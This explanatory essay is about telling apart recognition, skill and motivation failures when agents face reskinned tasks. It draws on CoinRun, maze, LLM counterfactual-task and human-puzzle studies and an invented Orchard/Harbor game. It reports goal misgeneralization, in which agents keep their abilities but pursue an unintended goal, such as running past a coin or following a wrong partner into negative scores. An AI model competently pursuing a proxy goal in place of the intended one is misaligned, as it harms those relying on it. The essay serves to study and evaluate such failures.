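# How to tell whether an agent that fails a reskinned task has lost recognition, skill or motivation

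## Three explanations for failure on a reskinned task

A reskinned task keeps the rules, available actions and rewards of a familiar task but changes its look, names or wording. An agent that does well on the original may do badly on the reskin for any of three reasons. It may no longer recognize the situation. It may know what to do but be unable to do it in the reskinned version. Or it may pursue the outcome only when certain cues are present, and the reskin lacks them. All three can produce similar behavior, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

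### The CoinRun agent

An experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform video game, shows the difficulty. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior brings reward. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, with its other abilities intact. In *coinrun videos*, a set of recordings from a replication at DeepMind, the agent still dodges monsters and obstacles, and the episode eventually times out with no reward.

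The agent may not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. It may recognize the coin but be unable to get to it. Or it may never have valued the coin, only the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been.

The second reading is the weakest, since the coins were within reach and the agent was clearing the obstacles around them. A control experiment also counts against it. In their replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*) made the coin invisible and found that the agent's average reward hardly changed, so the coins it did collect were probably ones it ran into while moving right. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with a slightly less clear result. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to coins would have, so the coin may have attracted it weakly.

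Neither control separates an agent that does not recognize the coin from one that does not value it, because in both cases the coin's visibility should make no difference. The original paper's introduction suggests that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", but the paper concludes from its experiments that the agent learned to move right. That conclusion has some independent support. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept going through it in all 114 episodes where it got that far, and the network's estimate of future reward barely responded to the coin.

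Changing the training levels fixes the behavior. Langosco and colleagues got far better results when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere. But both results come from newly trained agents, so they show that a network of this kind can learn to see and reach the coin and give little evidence about what the original agent saw.

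CoinRun with a moved coin is also not a pure reskin, because the layout changes and the coin looks the same. A new layout can require new routes, so some of the failure could in principle come from a harder task, an explanation that a pure reskin would rule out.

### Definitions, with an invented game

Orchard is a small game in which a gardener moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid and has 60 moves to reach a golden apple. A hedge blocks the way, and the gardener must pick up a ladder to cross it. Stepping into a pond ends the episode with no points. Harbor is the same game with a different skin.

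| Role in the rules | Orchard (original skin) | Harbor (reskin) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent moves | Gardener | Tugboat |
| Item needed to cross the barrier | Ladder | Red flag |
| Barrier | Hedge | Chain |
| Hazard that ends the episode | Pond | Whirlpool |
| Outcome, worth 10 points | Golden apple | Grey buoy |

A task consists of states (where everything is), actions, transitions (what each action does in each state) and rewards. The skin is the names, images, wording and framing used to present the task to the agent. A reskin replaces only the skin. Harbor is a reskin of Orchard because any sequence of moves that wins Orchard also wins Harbor from the same starting layout.

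In a recognition failure, the agent does not register what the situation is, what its objects do, or which state counts as the outcome. A Harbor agent with this fault steers into a whirlpool because it mistakes the whirlpool for open water.

Something close to this happened when Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of a game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the model received the board as a 64-by-64 table of numbers, it spent 200 to 300 actions bumping into boundaries and never reached the goal. It needed only 12 to 24 actions to finish when it received the same board as a picture. The rules and the prompt template were the same both times. This was a single trial, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large and the model evidently had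 the skill to finish the level.

In a competence failure, the agent recognizes the task and pursues the outcome but cannot do what success requires under the new skin. In Harbor, such an agent names every object correctly and sets off for the flag. But it learned to plan routes among hedges and ponds, and on the sea chart it plans such long detours that it uses up its 60 moves before arriving.

An agent like this usually still has the skill but fails to transfer it, though people tend to say the skill is lost. The evaluator can check by running Orchard again. If the agent still collects its 10 points there, it has not lost the skill. If its Orchard score has also fallen, the new skin cannot be the whole cause, and the evaluator should look for a change in the agent or in the test software.

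Motivational cue-dependence means that the agent pursues an outcome only when certain surface cues are present, although it could recognize and reach the outcome without them. Suppose the Harbor agent can report that the buoy is worth 10 points and can steer to it on request, but doesn't do so in ordinary play. If the buoy is painted gold, the agent goes straight to it. The paint provides no information about how to win, so it must be affecting whether the agent tries to reach the buoy.

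Lost motivation can take two forms. The agent may stop pursuing any goal, so that the tugboat drifts until its moves run out. Or it may pursue a different goal, so that the tugboat spends its moves circling a gold lamp on the quay. The drifting boat is easy to mistake for a confused one, but the circling boat is visibly good at something. The different goal may not be new. The agent may have been after gold things all along, and nobody could have noticed in Orchard because the apple was the only gold thing there. The same is true of the CoinRun agent if it never valued the coin, except that it was after a position rather than a color.

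Some evidence suggests that a single trained network can switch between goals depending on context. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that heads for a piece of cheese in some mazes and for the corner where the cheese used to be in others. Across about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two, three features of the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The improvement is real but modest. It makes motivational cue-dependence more plausible, but it isn't an instance of it, because the predictors were features of the maze and not of its skin.

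### When the agent does not know the outcome

One case is hard to classify as a failure of recognition or of motivation. The Harbor agent knows that flags open the chain and that whirlpools are fatal, and it can steer anywhere on the grid, but it has not worked out that the grey buoy replaces the golden apple from the original task. So it passes the buoy without slowing down, and an observer who knows that it understands the rules will be tempted to conclude that it does not care about the buoy.

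This is still a failure of recognition, specifically outcome recognition. The agent may be motivated to reach the goal but not know that the buoy is the goal. If the agent learns what the buoy is and then heads for it, the problem was missing knowledge. If it demonstrably understands what the buoy is and still sails past, a lack of motivation becomes the better explanation.

Object-goal navigation is a robot navigation task in which an agent must find an object, such as a flower vase, in an unfamiliar home and stop beside it. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that came within 0.25 meters of its goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, because it often walked on without stopping. When the researchers gave the same agent a correct list of the objects in view and the distance to the goal before each action, success rose to 89%, and failures after reaching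 the goal fell from 24% to 5%. This makes indifference a poor explanation for most of the failures, though an observer might have suspected it. Because the added text helped the agent both identify the object and judge its distance, the experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

Sometimes there is no fact about which new object is the old outcome. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the red line lay in the way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Shape and color had always gone together in training, so the agent could not have learned which one mattered. A designer who thinks of the task as "find the line" will count the red line as the reskinned outcome and the gem as the wrong object. Whether the agent failed to recognize the outcome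 or pursued a different one depends on what the outcome was supposed to be, and the designer has to decide that before the test.

### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

Published work mostly sorts failures in new settings into only two classes. In a capability generalization failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible and instead gets stuck, dies or acts at random. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its abilities and competently pursues an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization when reward is low and the behavior looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a mechanism without a goal. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a model as capable if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, gets it to do the task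 well.

The capability class includes failures of both perception and skill. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. The level, the controls and the coin's value are unchanged, so this is a true reskin by the definitions above, and the failure starts with what the agent sees. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent that must visit colored spheres in the right order gets stuck near the top of the map when its view is upside down. "Capability failure" is a fair name for both, but it could lead an evaluator to recommend more jumping practice for an agent that needs to see the game more accurately.

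The quick-tuning condition can also classify a failure of outcome recognition as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the Harbor agent keeps circling the lamp, but goes to the buoy once it is told in one added sentence that the buoy is the new apple. By this definition, the agent was capable all along, so its earlier behavior counts as goal misgeneralization even if it lacked only that information.

Some papers use these labels even more loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that gets stuck when its goal or the surrounding lava moves, and calls this goal misgeneralization, although Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck as a failure of capability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) is more careful. It checks how its agents perform on levels where the intended and unintended goals agree, and scores them on the unintended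 goal, before attributing low reward to the wrong goal. Some faults belong to both classes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent with false beliefs about which targets it can reach will misjudge its own abilities and choose bad targets.

Benchmarks for game-playing agents sometimes make the distinction that the two-way scheme omits. *GameWorld* (2026) separates perception failures from failures of fine-grained action, and also has categories for instruction-following and long-horizon memory, but it has none for motive. It classes an agent that disregards part of its instructions as an instruction-following failure, as it does one that breaks the required output format, and the label does not distinguish an agent that missed the instruction from one that understood it and did something else.

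### Why the diagnosis matters

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. An agent that cannot recognize the objects in the new skin needs a clearer presentation or an explanation of what they are. An agent that cannot transfer its skill needs practice under varied skins. Neither remedy will probably help an agent whose goal was gold things. It needs training that separates gold from the intended outcome, much as placing the coins randomly separated the coin from the end of the level.

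The wrong remedy can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that predicts the resulting reward. Improving the first model should reduce incompetent behavior, but if the reward model is biased, the improvement also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

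A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a confused one, as the colored-spheres task shows on a small scale. Shah and colleagues paired their agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the partner and accumulated large negative scores, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019), an early statement of the two-way distinction, concludes that for some systems total confusion in a new situation may be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

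The danger of goal misgeneralization is easier to show in toy environments than in the real world. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found no case of real-world harm from it, and noted that it is often hard to distinguish from a failure of capability because a wrong goal can also produce poor performance. Her example is a skin-cancer classifier that learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumors. Even though it may be very good at finding rulers, a clinic would see a classifier that is bad at finding cancer. Hadshar expects that systems that fail this visibly are unlikely to be deployed.

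## Building a reskin that changes only the surface

Before blaming a failure on a new skin, an evaluator has to know that nothing else changed. Reinforcement learning offers an exact test. It describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state and reward with a fixed probability. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, define a relabeling of such a process by two kinds of one-to-one map. A map *f* pairs every old state with a new state. For each old state *s*, a map *g*ₛ pairs every action available there with an action available in the matching new state. The relabeling is valid if, for every state *s*, action *a*, next state *s′* and reward *r*,

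p(s′, r | s, a) = p′(f(s′), r | f(s), gₛ(a)),

where p gives the probabilities in the old task and p′ those in the new one. Matching actions in matching states must lead to matching results, equally often and for the same reward.

Joosten and Küfer show that the optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) of the two tasks then correspond one to one. In fact, any policy earns the same average return when it is translated into the new labels. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) describes this result for homomorphisms, looser mappings that can merge several old states into one. A reskin shouldn't merge states, because the merged task is smaller and may be easier to learn.

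### A four-state example

Orchard can shrink to four states: the gardener has no ladder, holds the ladder, has reached the apple, or has fallen into the pond. Reaching the apple or the pond ends the episode. Orchard's two actions, "fetch" and "cross", become "hoist" and "sail" in Harbor.

| Orchard | Harbor | Result in both games |
|---|---|---|
| No ladder, fetch | No flag, hoist | The agent now has the ladder or flag |
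| No ladder, cross | No flag, sail | Pond or whirlpool, 0 points |
| Ladder, fetch | Flag, hoist | Nothing changes |
| Ladder, cross | Flag, sail | 90%: apple or buoy, 10 points; 10%: pond or whirlpool, 0 points |

The best plan is to fetch and then cross in Orchard, or to hoist and then sail in Harbor. Each earns an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. In Orchard, a player who chooses by coin flip drowns on the first move half the time and otherwise ends up crossing with the ladder, for an average of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 points. Choosing by coin flip gives the same average in Harbor.

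Suppose a bug lets the tugboat through the chain without a flag, with the same 90% chance of reaching the buoy. The best possible score is still 9, so an evaluator who checked only that score would accept this reskin. But the flag no longer matters, so the coin-flipping player now averages 9 too, and an agent that had no idea what flags were for would look fully competent. The evaluator can compare every row of the table if the game is small, and can catch many such bugs in a large game by comparing the scores of several different policies.

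The equation also leaves out what the agent sees. If Harbor showed the buoy and the whirlpool as identical grey circles, every transition would still match, but no agent could tell the prize from the hazard. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates game environments automatically. Its code has separate layers for the rules, the choice of what information reaches the agent, and the way that information appears as text or images. This structure is useful because a fair reskin changes only the last layer. The new skin must also distinguish everything the old one did, and any instructions or legend must be true.

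### Equal structure, unequal difficulty

A perfect planner does equally well in a task and its reskin, but an agent that relies on names or images may not. People are the best-studied example. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reviews experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and with disguised versions that have the same states and moves. The hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest. Versions in which monsters change the sizes of the globes they hold took about twice as long as versions in which they pass the globes around. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to working memory, since a player has to imagine a globe's new size before checking whether the change is legal. Once people had mastered the rules, they moved quickly to the solution, at a similar speed in every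 version.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), players had to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, but nobody told them the goal. Each version of the game had 120 new players. They took an average of 1.8 minutes with the original graphics and 4.3 minutes when plain colored blocks replaced the objects and ladders. When the researchers hid every visual clue about objects, the average rose to 20 minutes.

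A rewrite that keeps the correct answer but adds work is not a reskin. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) disguised reasoning problems by, for example, inserting detours into walking directions or replacing the numbers in a series with 32-character codes. Average accuracy fell by 47% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5. But the detours require more arithmetic, and the codes hide the quantities that form the pattern. One example also loses information by turning "brother" into "sister-in-law's husband", which could equally mean the husband of a wife's sister. A model that fails such a problem may still have recognized it.

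### Four classes of cue

Surface cues differ in what they tell the agent, and a reskin can remove each kind separately.

| What the cue tells the agent | Example in Orchard | A change aimed at this cue |
|---|---|---|
| Which task this is | The title and the familiar opening text | Give the game a new title and introduction |
| What an object does | A ladder looks climbable | Replace the ladder with a red flag |
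| Which state is the outcome | A golden apple looks like a prize | Replace the apple with a buoy |
| What setting it is in | Trees, grass and a gardener | Move the same ladder, hedge and apple to a harbor |

The full Harbor skin changes all four classes at once, so an agent's failure there doesn't reveal which change mattered. Starting from Orchard and changing one class at a time is better, though the classes can still overlap. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of Dubey and colleagues' 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone did in the original. The blocks concealed both what the key was for and which object ended the game. Similarly, replacing a golden apple with a grey buoy removes both the apple and the gold. Gold may be a motive cue, a feature that triggers pursuit without carrying any information about how to succeed. A golden buoy would change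 the object while keeping that possible cue.

The full reskin is still worth running, because the effects of single changes may not add up. In the key-and-door game, hiding which blocks were real objects raised the average time by 5.9 minutes, and giving every platform and ladder a different texture raised it by 5.8. Adding both increases to the original time gives 13.5 minutes, but players took 20 minutes on the version that concealed everything. The 20-minute figure is rough because many players quit and the researchers had to raise the pay.

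Changes should also be made in steps. An object can keep its picture under a new name, then become a plain block, then get a picture that suggests the wrong use. Players took 4.3 minutes with plain blocks but 6.1 when the enemy and spikes looked like coins and ice cream and the key and door looked dangerous. An evaluator who tested only the misleading version could not have separated the effect of losing a helpful cue from the effect of adding a harmful one. Researchers have also applied graded renaming to Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle.

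A reskin test needs more than one new skin, because each skin changes how the agent behaves. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same four stages and four types of action but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. They ran three language models through 1,890 sessions, giving them ten different personalities. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the assigned personality did. Models talked most in the outbreak game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the jewel theft game.

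These habits were not always useful. More reading went with more success in the computer game, but more talking went with less success in the medical game for two of the three models, as did more testing in the mystery. The games are nearly reskins of one another, but they vary from five to seven characters and from 12 to 15 documents. Even so, they show how an agent could do worse in Harbor because of what it associates with harbors, without having lost anything it knew in Orchard. That explanation becomes less likely if the agent also fails in versions set in a space station and a kitchen.

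### Choosing the labels

Made-up names can add new associations even when they are meant to remove existing ones. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested this with a game in which an agent must open every door of a vault within a limited number of actions. Examining a door yields a random key and a shard, and one pair of shards combines into a machine that supplies the missing keys. The researchers assigned new labels at random in every episode so that no label would consistently favor one role. They compared three kinds of label, giving a Claude Opus agent 40 episodes with each in identical worlds.

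| Labels | Example | Episodes solved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | The agent invented game mechanics |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | The agent lost track of its items |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | Neither problem appeared |

With the nonsense words, the agent made up a hint about fusing three objects, a "rune-sphere" that reset the vault, and its own victory messages. One of the words, "varmkey", ends in "key", which is an object in the game. With random strings, the agent misremembered what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. An evaluator who used only those strings might have concluded that the agent couldn't solve the puzzle without familiar names, although the single letters were just as meaningless.

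The scores for nonsense words and single letters are too close to tell apart with 40 episodes each. Only the transcripts show that one set of labels was distorting the agent's behavior. The comparison also lacks a version with ordinary names, so it can't show how much removing the names lowered performance. Single letters suited this game and this model, but another agent might need different labels. A short pilot that tries several kinds of label, and checks that the agent can copy each one correctly, is an easy precaution.

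### When the skin misleads

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a skin contradicts the rules. They kept the dynamics and rewards of three environments and inverted only what the agent saw, in a test they call "skin inverse". They report a performance drop of 68.8%. The individual scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a percentage of the estimated best reward, show how different the failures were:

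- **Field detection, 26.67%.** The display reversed the strength of an electromagnetic field, so that 0 appeared as 3. A warning mentioned possible inversions, and the model often suspected one, but it couldn't turn the suspicion into reliable play.
- **Grid navigation, 0%.** Walls looked like paths and paths like walls, while the legend still gave the old meanings. The model worked out the swap after moving through an apparent wall, but explored too inefficiently to find the treasure in 40 steps.
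- **Picture completion, 8.62%.** Each color number appeared as 15 minus its true value. The model kept copying the displayed number despite repeated error messages.

Because the legends were false, these environments measure how well an agent overcomes misinformation. A neutral reskin of the grid would change the symbols and include a legend that describes them correctly. The score of zero on the grid is especially hard to interpret because the model had understood the symbols by then. We would have to run the same grid with a correct legend to find out whether the model would have found the treasure without being misled.

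### When only the action names change

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. Trajectory fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded action sequences, usually from a stronger model. An agent trained this way might learn what the actions do, or only which words to produce. Across 16 environments, the researchers replaced the action names with synonyms in one version and with meaningless symbols in another. The agent still received a full description of every action, and the tasks and the effects of the actions stayed the same.

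In WebShop, a simulated online store, the fine-tuned agent AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. A closer comparison uses the same model before and after fine-tuning. In the household game ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B initially scored 50.5 with the original names, 49 with synonyms and 45 with symbols. Fine-tuning raised its score with the original names to 55 but lowered the other two to 44 and 36.

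In one example from the transcripts, an agent in the store kept trying to "click" after the environment had told it to use "press". To measure this habit, Gu and colleagues offered agents both names for every action. For each task, they added 1 to the number of times the agent used the old names and the new names, to avoid dividing by zero, and divided the old count by the new one. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks. An agent that used the old name seven times and the new one once in one task, and did the reverse in another, would have ratios of 4 and 1/4 and a mean of 1, which indicates no preference. They ran everything twice, listing the old names first in one run and the new names first in the other, in case agents favored whichever came first.

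The larger AgentLM-70b scored 9.91 on this measure in ALFWorld, a strong preference for the old names, but 0.93 in WebShop. Yet when the old names were removed, its performance fell much further in WebShop (from 50.2 to 2.33 and 0) than in ALFWorld (from 50 to 45 and 35). So a preference for the old names can't be the whole explanation. Seeing the familiar names somewhere in the prompt may be enough to keep the agent following its learned routine, but the experiment doesn't test that.

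### Controls

The evaluator should first run a solver that doesn't use names, such as an ordinary search program that receives the states only as numbers. If the solver needs 12 moves to win a given Orchard layout, it should also need 12 in the matching Harbor layout. A different result means that the reskin has changed the rules. This check keeps the evaluator from blaming the agent for failing a task that has become longer or impossible.

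Running a random policy helps avoid mistaking luck for skill. In the faulty four-state Harbor, it would have averaged 9 instead of 4.5, revealing that the task didn't require a flag. Its score can also help interpret low scores, especially those that fall below it. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a visible princess and several hidden rewards. Human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a random agent collected almost four times as much reward. The players had no trouble moving around, but they had assumed that the princess was the goal.

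Even with identical rules, one skin may be harder to see or read. An agent new to both skins can reveal this, because it has no familiarity to lose. Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on smaller versions of their game. The agent did not do significantly worse when they hid what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player, so the extra time people needed for those versions probably came from losing the use of their prior knowledge. But the agent needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers suspect this is because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar images alike. Their averages include only the training runs that succeeded, which could hide some differences in difficulty.

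Every large language model has some history in this sense, since all of them were trained on text about orchards and harbors. The usual, imperfect substitute is a model that hasn't had the fine-tuning in question. GPT-5-mini's WebShop score barely changed when synonyms replaced the action names, going from 36.2 to 34.2, but it fell to 1.25 with symbols. Some of the fine-tuned agents' decline with symbols may therefore have come from the symbols themselves. Those agents' results with synonyms are better evidence that training was responsible.

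Every Orchard layout gets a Harbor twin with the same starting position, random seed and move limit, and the evaluator compares results within each pair. Without this pairing, easier levels could hide the harm a skin does, and harder levels could make a harmless skin look damaging. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which used different games for the two conditions, seven models averaged 40.69% in environments with counterintuitive descriptions and 34.86% in those with ordinary ones. When the researchers inverted the display of the same games, performance fell. They concluded that the counterintuitive environments had probably been simpler.

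Finally, rerunning the original skin helps avoid mistaking a change in the agent or the test software for an effect of the new skin. If the agent remembers earlier episodes, what it learns in Orchard may also help it in Harbor and hide a drop in performance caused by the new skin. In that case, half of the runs should begin with Harbor, or a fresh copy of the agent should play each version, much as Dubey and colleagues used new players for every game.

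## Testing whether the agent still recognizes the task

The simplest way to find out whether an agent recognizes a reskinned task is to ask it an easy question about the new version. If it can't say what the red flag in Harbor is for, its first problem is probably recognition rather than planning. Answering this kind of question, called a comprehension check, requires understanding the new version but little of the skill that the full task demands.

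### Comprehension checks

The method comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, who gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 27 + 62 equals 100. A model could fail because it can't add in base 9, or because it ignored the instruction and added in base 10. So the researchers gave the same instruction but only asked which number comes next, which is a much simpler task. In base 9, 20 comes after 18, and 21 comes after 20. Of the 200 questions, half used numbers ending in 8, where the model has to carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, where it must not.

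| Model (2023 version) | Base-10 addition | Base-9 addition | Next number in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 23.4% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 6.6% | 77% |
| Claude | 99.8% | 0.2% | 47.5% |
| PaLM-2 | 98.7% | 2.2% | 53.5% |

The addition scores are for direct answers. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's base-9 score only to 38.6%.

GPT-4 mostly understood the notation and still got more than three quarters of the sums wrong. If all 20 of its mistakes on the check involved numbers ending in 8, it would have carried correctly 80% of the time. Confusion about the notation might then explain roughly 20 points of its 77-point drop, but most of the drop would still need another explanation.

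Claude and PaLM-2, by contrast, scored close to 50%, which is what a model would score if it ignored the instruction and counted in base 10. Such a model would correctly say that 21 comes after 20 but wrongly say that 19 comes after 18. The check therefore gives no evidence that either model understood base 9. Wu and colleagues argue that a fall in addition accuracy from near-perfect to near-zero is still strong evidence of procedures tied to base 10. They may be right, but these results can't show how well either model would have added if it had understood the notation. Before using any check, an evaluator should work out what an agent would score if it assumed that nothing had changed.

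A low score on a check can also reflect a lack of skill. The same researchers invented ThonPy, a programming language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. One check asked for item 4 of "qrstu", which is "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. They acknowledge that even this requires some ability to evaluate programs. GPT-3.5 clearly had that ability, because it answered 97.1% of such questions correctly under Python's rules. Under ThonPy's rules, it answered only 21.3% correctly. An evaluator can apply the same control to a reskin by asking equivalent questions in Orchard and Harbor and comparing the answers.

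### Checks for an agent that acts

Base-9 addition turns on one unfamiliar fact, whereas an agent in a game has several things to recognize. Each can have its own check.

| What the agent must recognize | Check in Harbor | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What each object does | Match the tugboat, flag, chain, whirlpool and buoy with their five roles | The flag opens the way past the chain, and so on |
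| What will happen next | The tugboat has no flag and tries to cross the chain. Where is it afterward? | On the same square |
| Which state is the outcome | Choose the finished game from pictures of the boat at the buoy, the flag and the lamp | The boat at the buoy |

The third check is necessary because an agent can pass the first two and still not recognize that the buoy has replaced the apple. The wrong answers should resemble the right one, so a picture of the boat beside a gold lamp is a better wrong answer than a picture of an empty sea.

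These checks need baselines too. An agent that matches the five objects with the five roles at random will get one right on average. Accuracy at predicting the next state can be even more misleading. Harbor has 100 squares, and an ordinary move changes only two of them, the one the boat leaves and the one it enters, so an agent that always predicts no change will get 98% of the squares right. *ScratchWorld* (2026), a test of whether models can predict what small programs will do, avoids this problem by scoring the fields that change. In its example game, where the player catches falling apples, a model that fails to predict one catch will have the wrong game score from then on, but its overall accuracy will stay high because it copies hundreds of unchanged fields correctly.

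If the prompt includes a legend, a language model can pass the role check by copying from it. Questions about consequences are harder to answer by copying, but a model that answers correctly may still not use the information when it acts. In a chess test, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. GPT-4 always stated the new positions correctly, but its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 73.8% to 50%, the same as guessing. In another test, they rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees and asked for the coordinates of three objects in a room. GPT-4 listed the new directions correctly for all 100 rooms, but placed all three objects correctly in only six. Guessing would have given about 17 correct rooms, so the errors were probably systematic.

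In cases like these, it helps to repeat the check at the point in the task where the agent goes wrong. The evaluator should pause the episode and ask a copy of the agent, because the question may remind the original agent of something it had overlooked.

A check can also leave out something the task requires. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT models letter puzzles with shuffled alphabets and checked whether they could tell which letter came before or after a given one. The models generally did well on this check. But *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) points out that some of these puzzles also require precise counting to find a letter's position in the new alphabet, which the check didn't test. GPT-4 solved them about as well as people did once it could run code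 to do the counting.

Recent agents are still much better at answering questions about a task than at doing it. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents arbitrary rules for computer and robot tasks, such as which items to select or in what order to stack objects. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the robot tasks. The most likely reason is that it had difficulty controlling the robot, since it succeeded in 76% of its computer-use runs through the same kind of interface.

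Their benchmark also tests recognition through action. Every task comes in three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules, so an agent that follows a fixed habit can pass at most one. GPT-6 Astra passed all three versions of only 38% of the computer tasks. Unreliability alone could explain much of this low score, though the agent may also have often missed which rule applied. An agent that passed each version 76% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all three only 44% of the time (0.76³).

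### When the agent can't answer questions

The CoinRun agent can't describe what it sees, so an evaluator has to infer recognition from its behavior or decode it from the network's internal activations. Behavior can reveal lost recognition, as it did in the key-and-door game that Dubey and colleagues gave to human players. When plain blocks hid what the objects were, most players no longer reached the key before the door. Even after finding the key, they spent a larger share of their total time getting to the door, which suggests they didn't know what the key was for. In the hardest version, which hid all the object cues, players' paths looked almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game.

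Total deaths can exaggerate how much worse players are at recognizing hazards, because players who spend longer in a game have more chances to die. Average deaths rose from 3.3 in the original to 11.1 with plain blocks and 40 in the hardest version, but average playing time also rose, from 1.8 minutes to 4.3 and 20. Dividing average deaths by average minutes gives about 1.8 per minute in the original, 2.6 with plain blocks and 2.0 in the hardest version, so the rates differ much less than the totals. A better measure would be whether a player avoids each kind of hazard the first time it appears, before learning from experience what it does.

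For a Harbor agent, avoiding whirlpools is also a better test of recognition than heading for the buoy, which depends on wanting the buoy as well as recognizing the task. An agent that wants the gold lamp instead still has a reason to avoid whirlpools, because they end the episode.

Failure to recognize a task can reduce motivation. People finished the original key-and-door game quickly for $1, but so many abandoned the hardest version, which had the same rules and goal, that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25. An evaluator who saw only that players quit might have concluded that they didn't care about finishing. When an agent gives up early, evaluators should check whether it recognizes the task before drawing conclusions about its motivation.

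### Noticing that old knowledge applies

An agent may understand every object in Harbor without noticing that it already knows how to win the game. Gick and Holyoak's experiments in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) separated noticing that a known solution fits a problem from applying it. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Without preparation, 8% of students thought of it.

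In a later experiment, students first memorized three stories. In one, a general has to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The researchers told 12 students that one of the stories might help with the tumor problem, without saying which one or how. Eleven of them (92%) found the solution, compared with three of the 15 students (20%) who got no hint.

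Memory doesn't explain the difference. The students with the hint had recalled an average of 32 of the story's 43 statements, and those without it 34. Both groups had the same knowledge available, but most students didn't think to use it unless prompted.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many students noticed the connection unaided. Suppose that a fraction *n* did, and that they then did as well as the students with the hint, while everyone else did as well as people who had read no story:

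0.20 = 0.92*n* + 0.08(1 − *n*)

This gives *n* = 0.12/0.84, or about 14%, which is two of the 15 students. Gick and Holyoak similarly concluded from the students' own reports that at most three had noticed, and perhaps only one.

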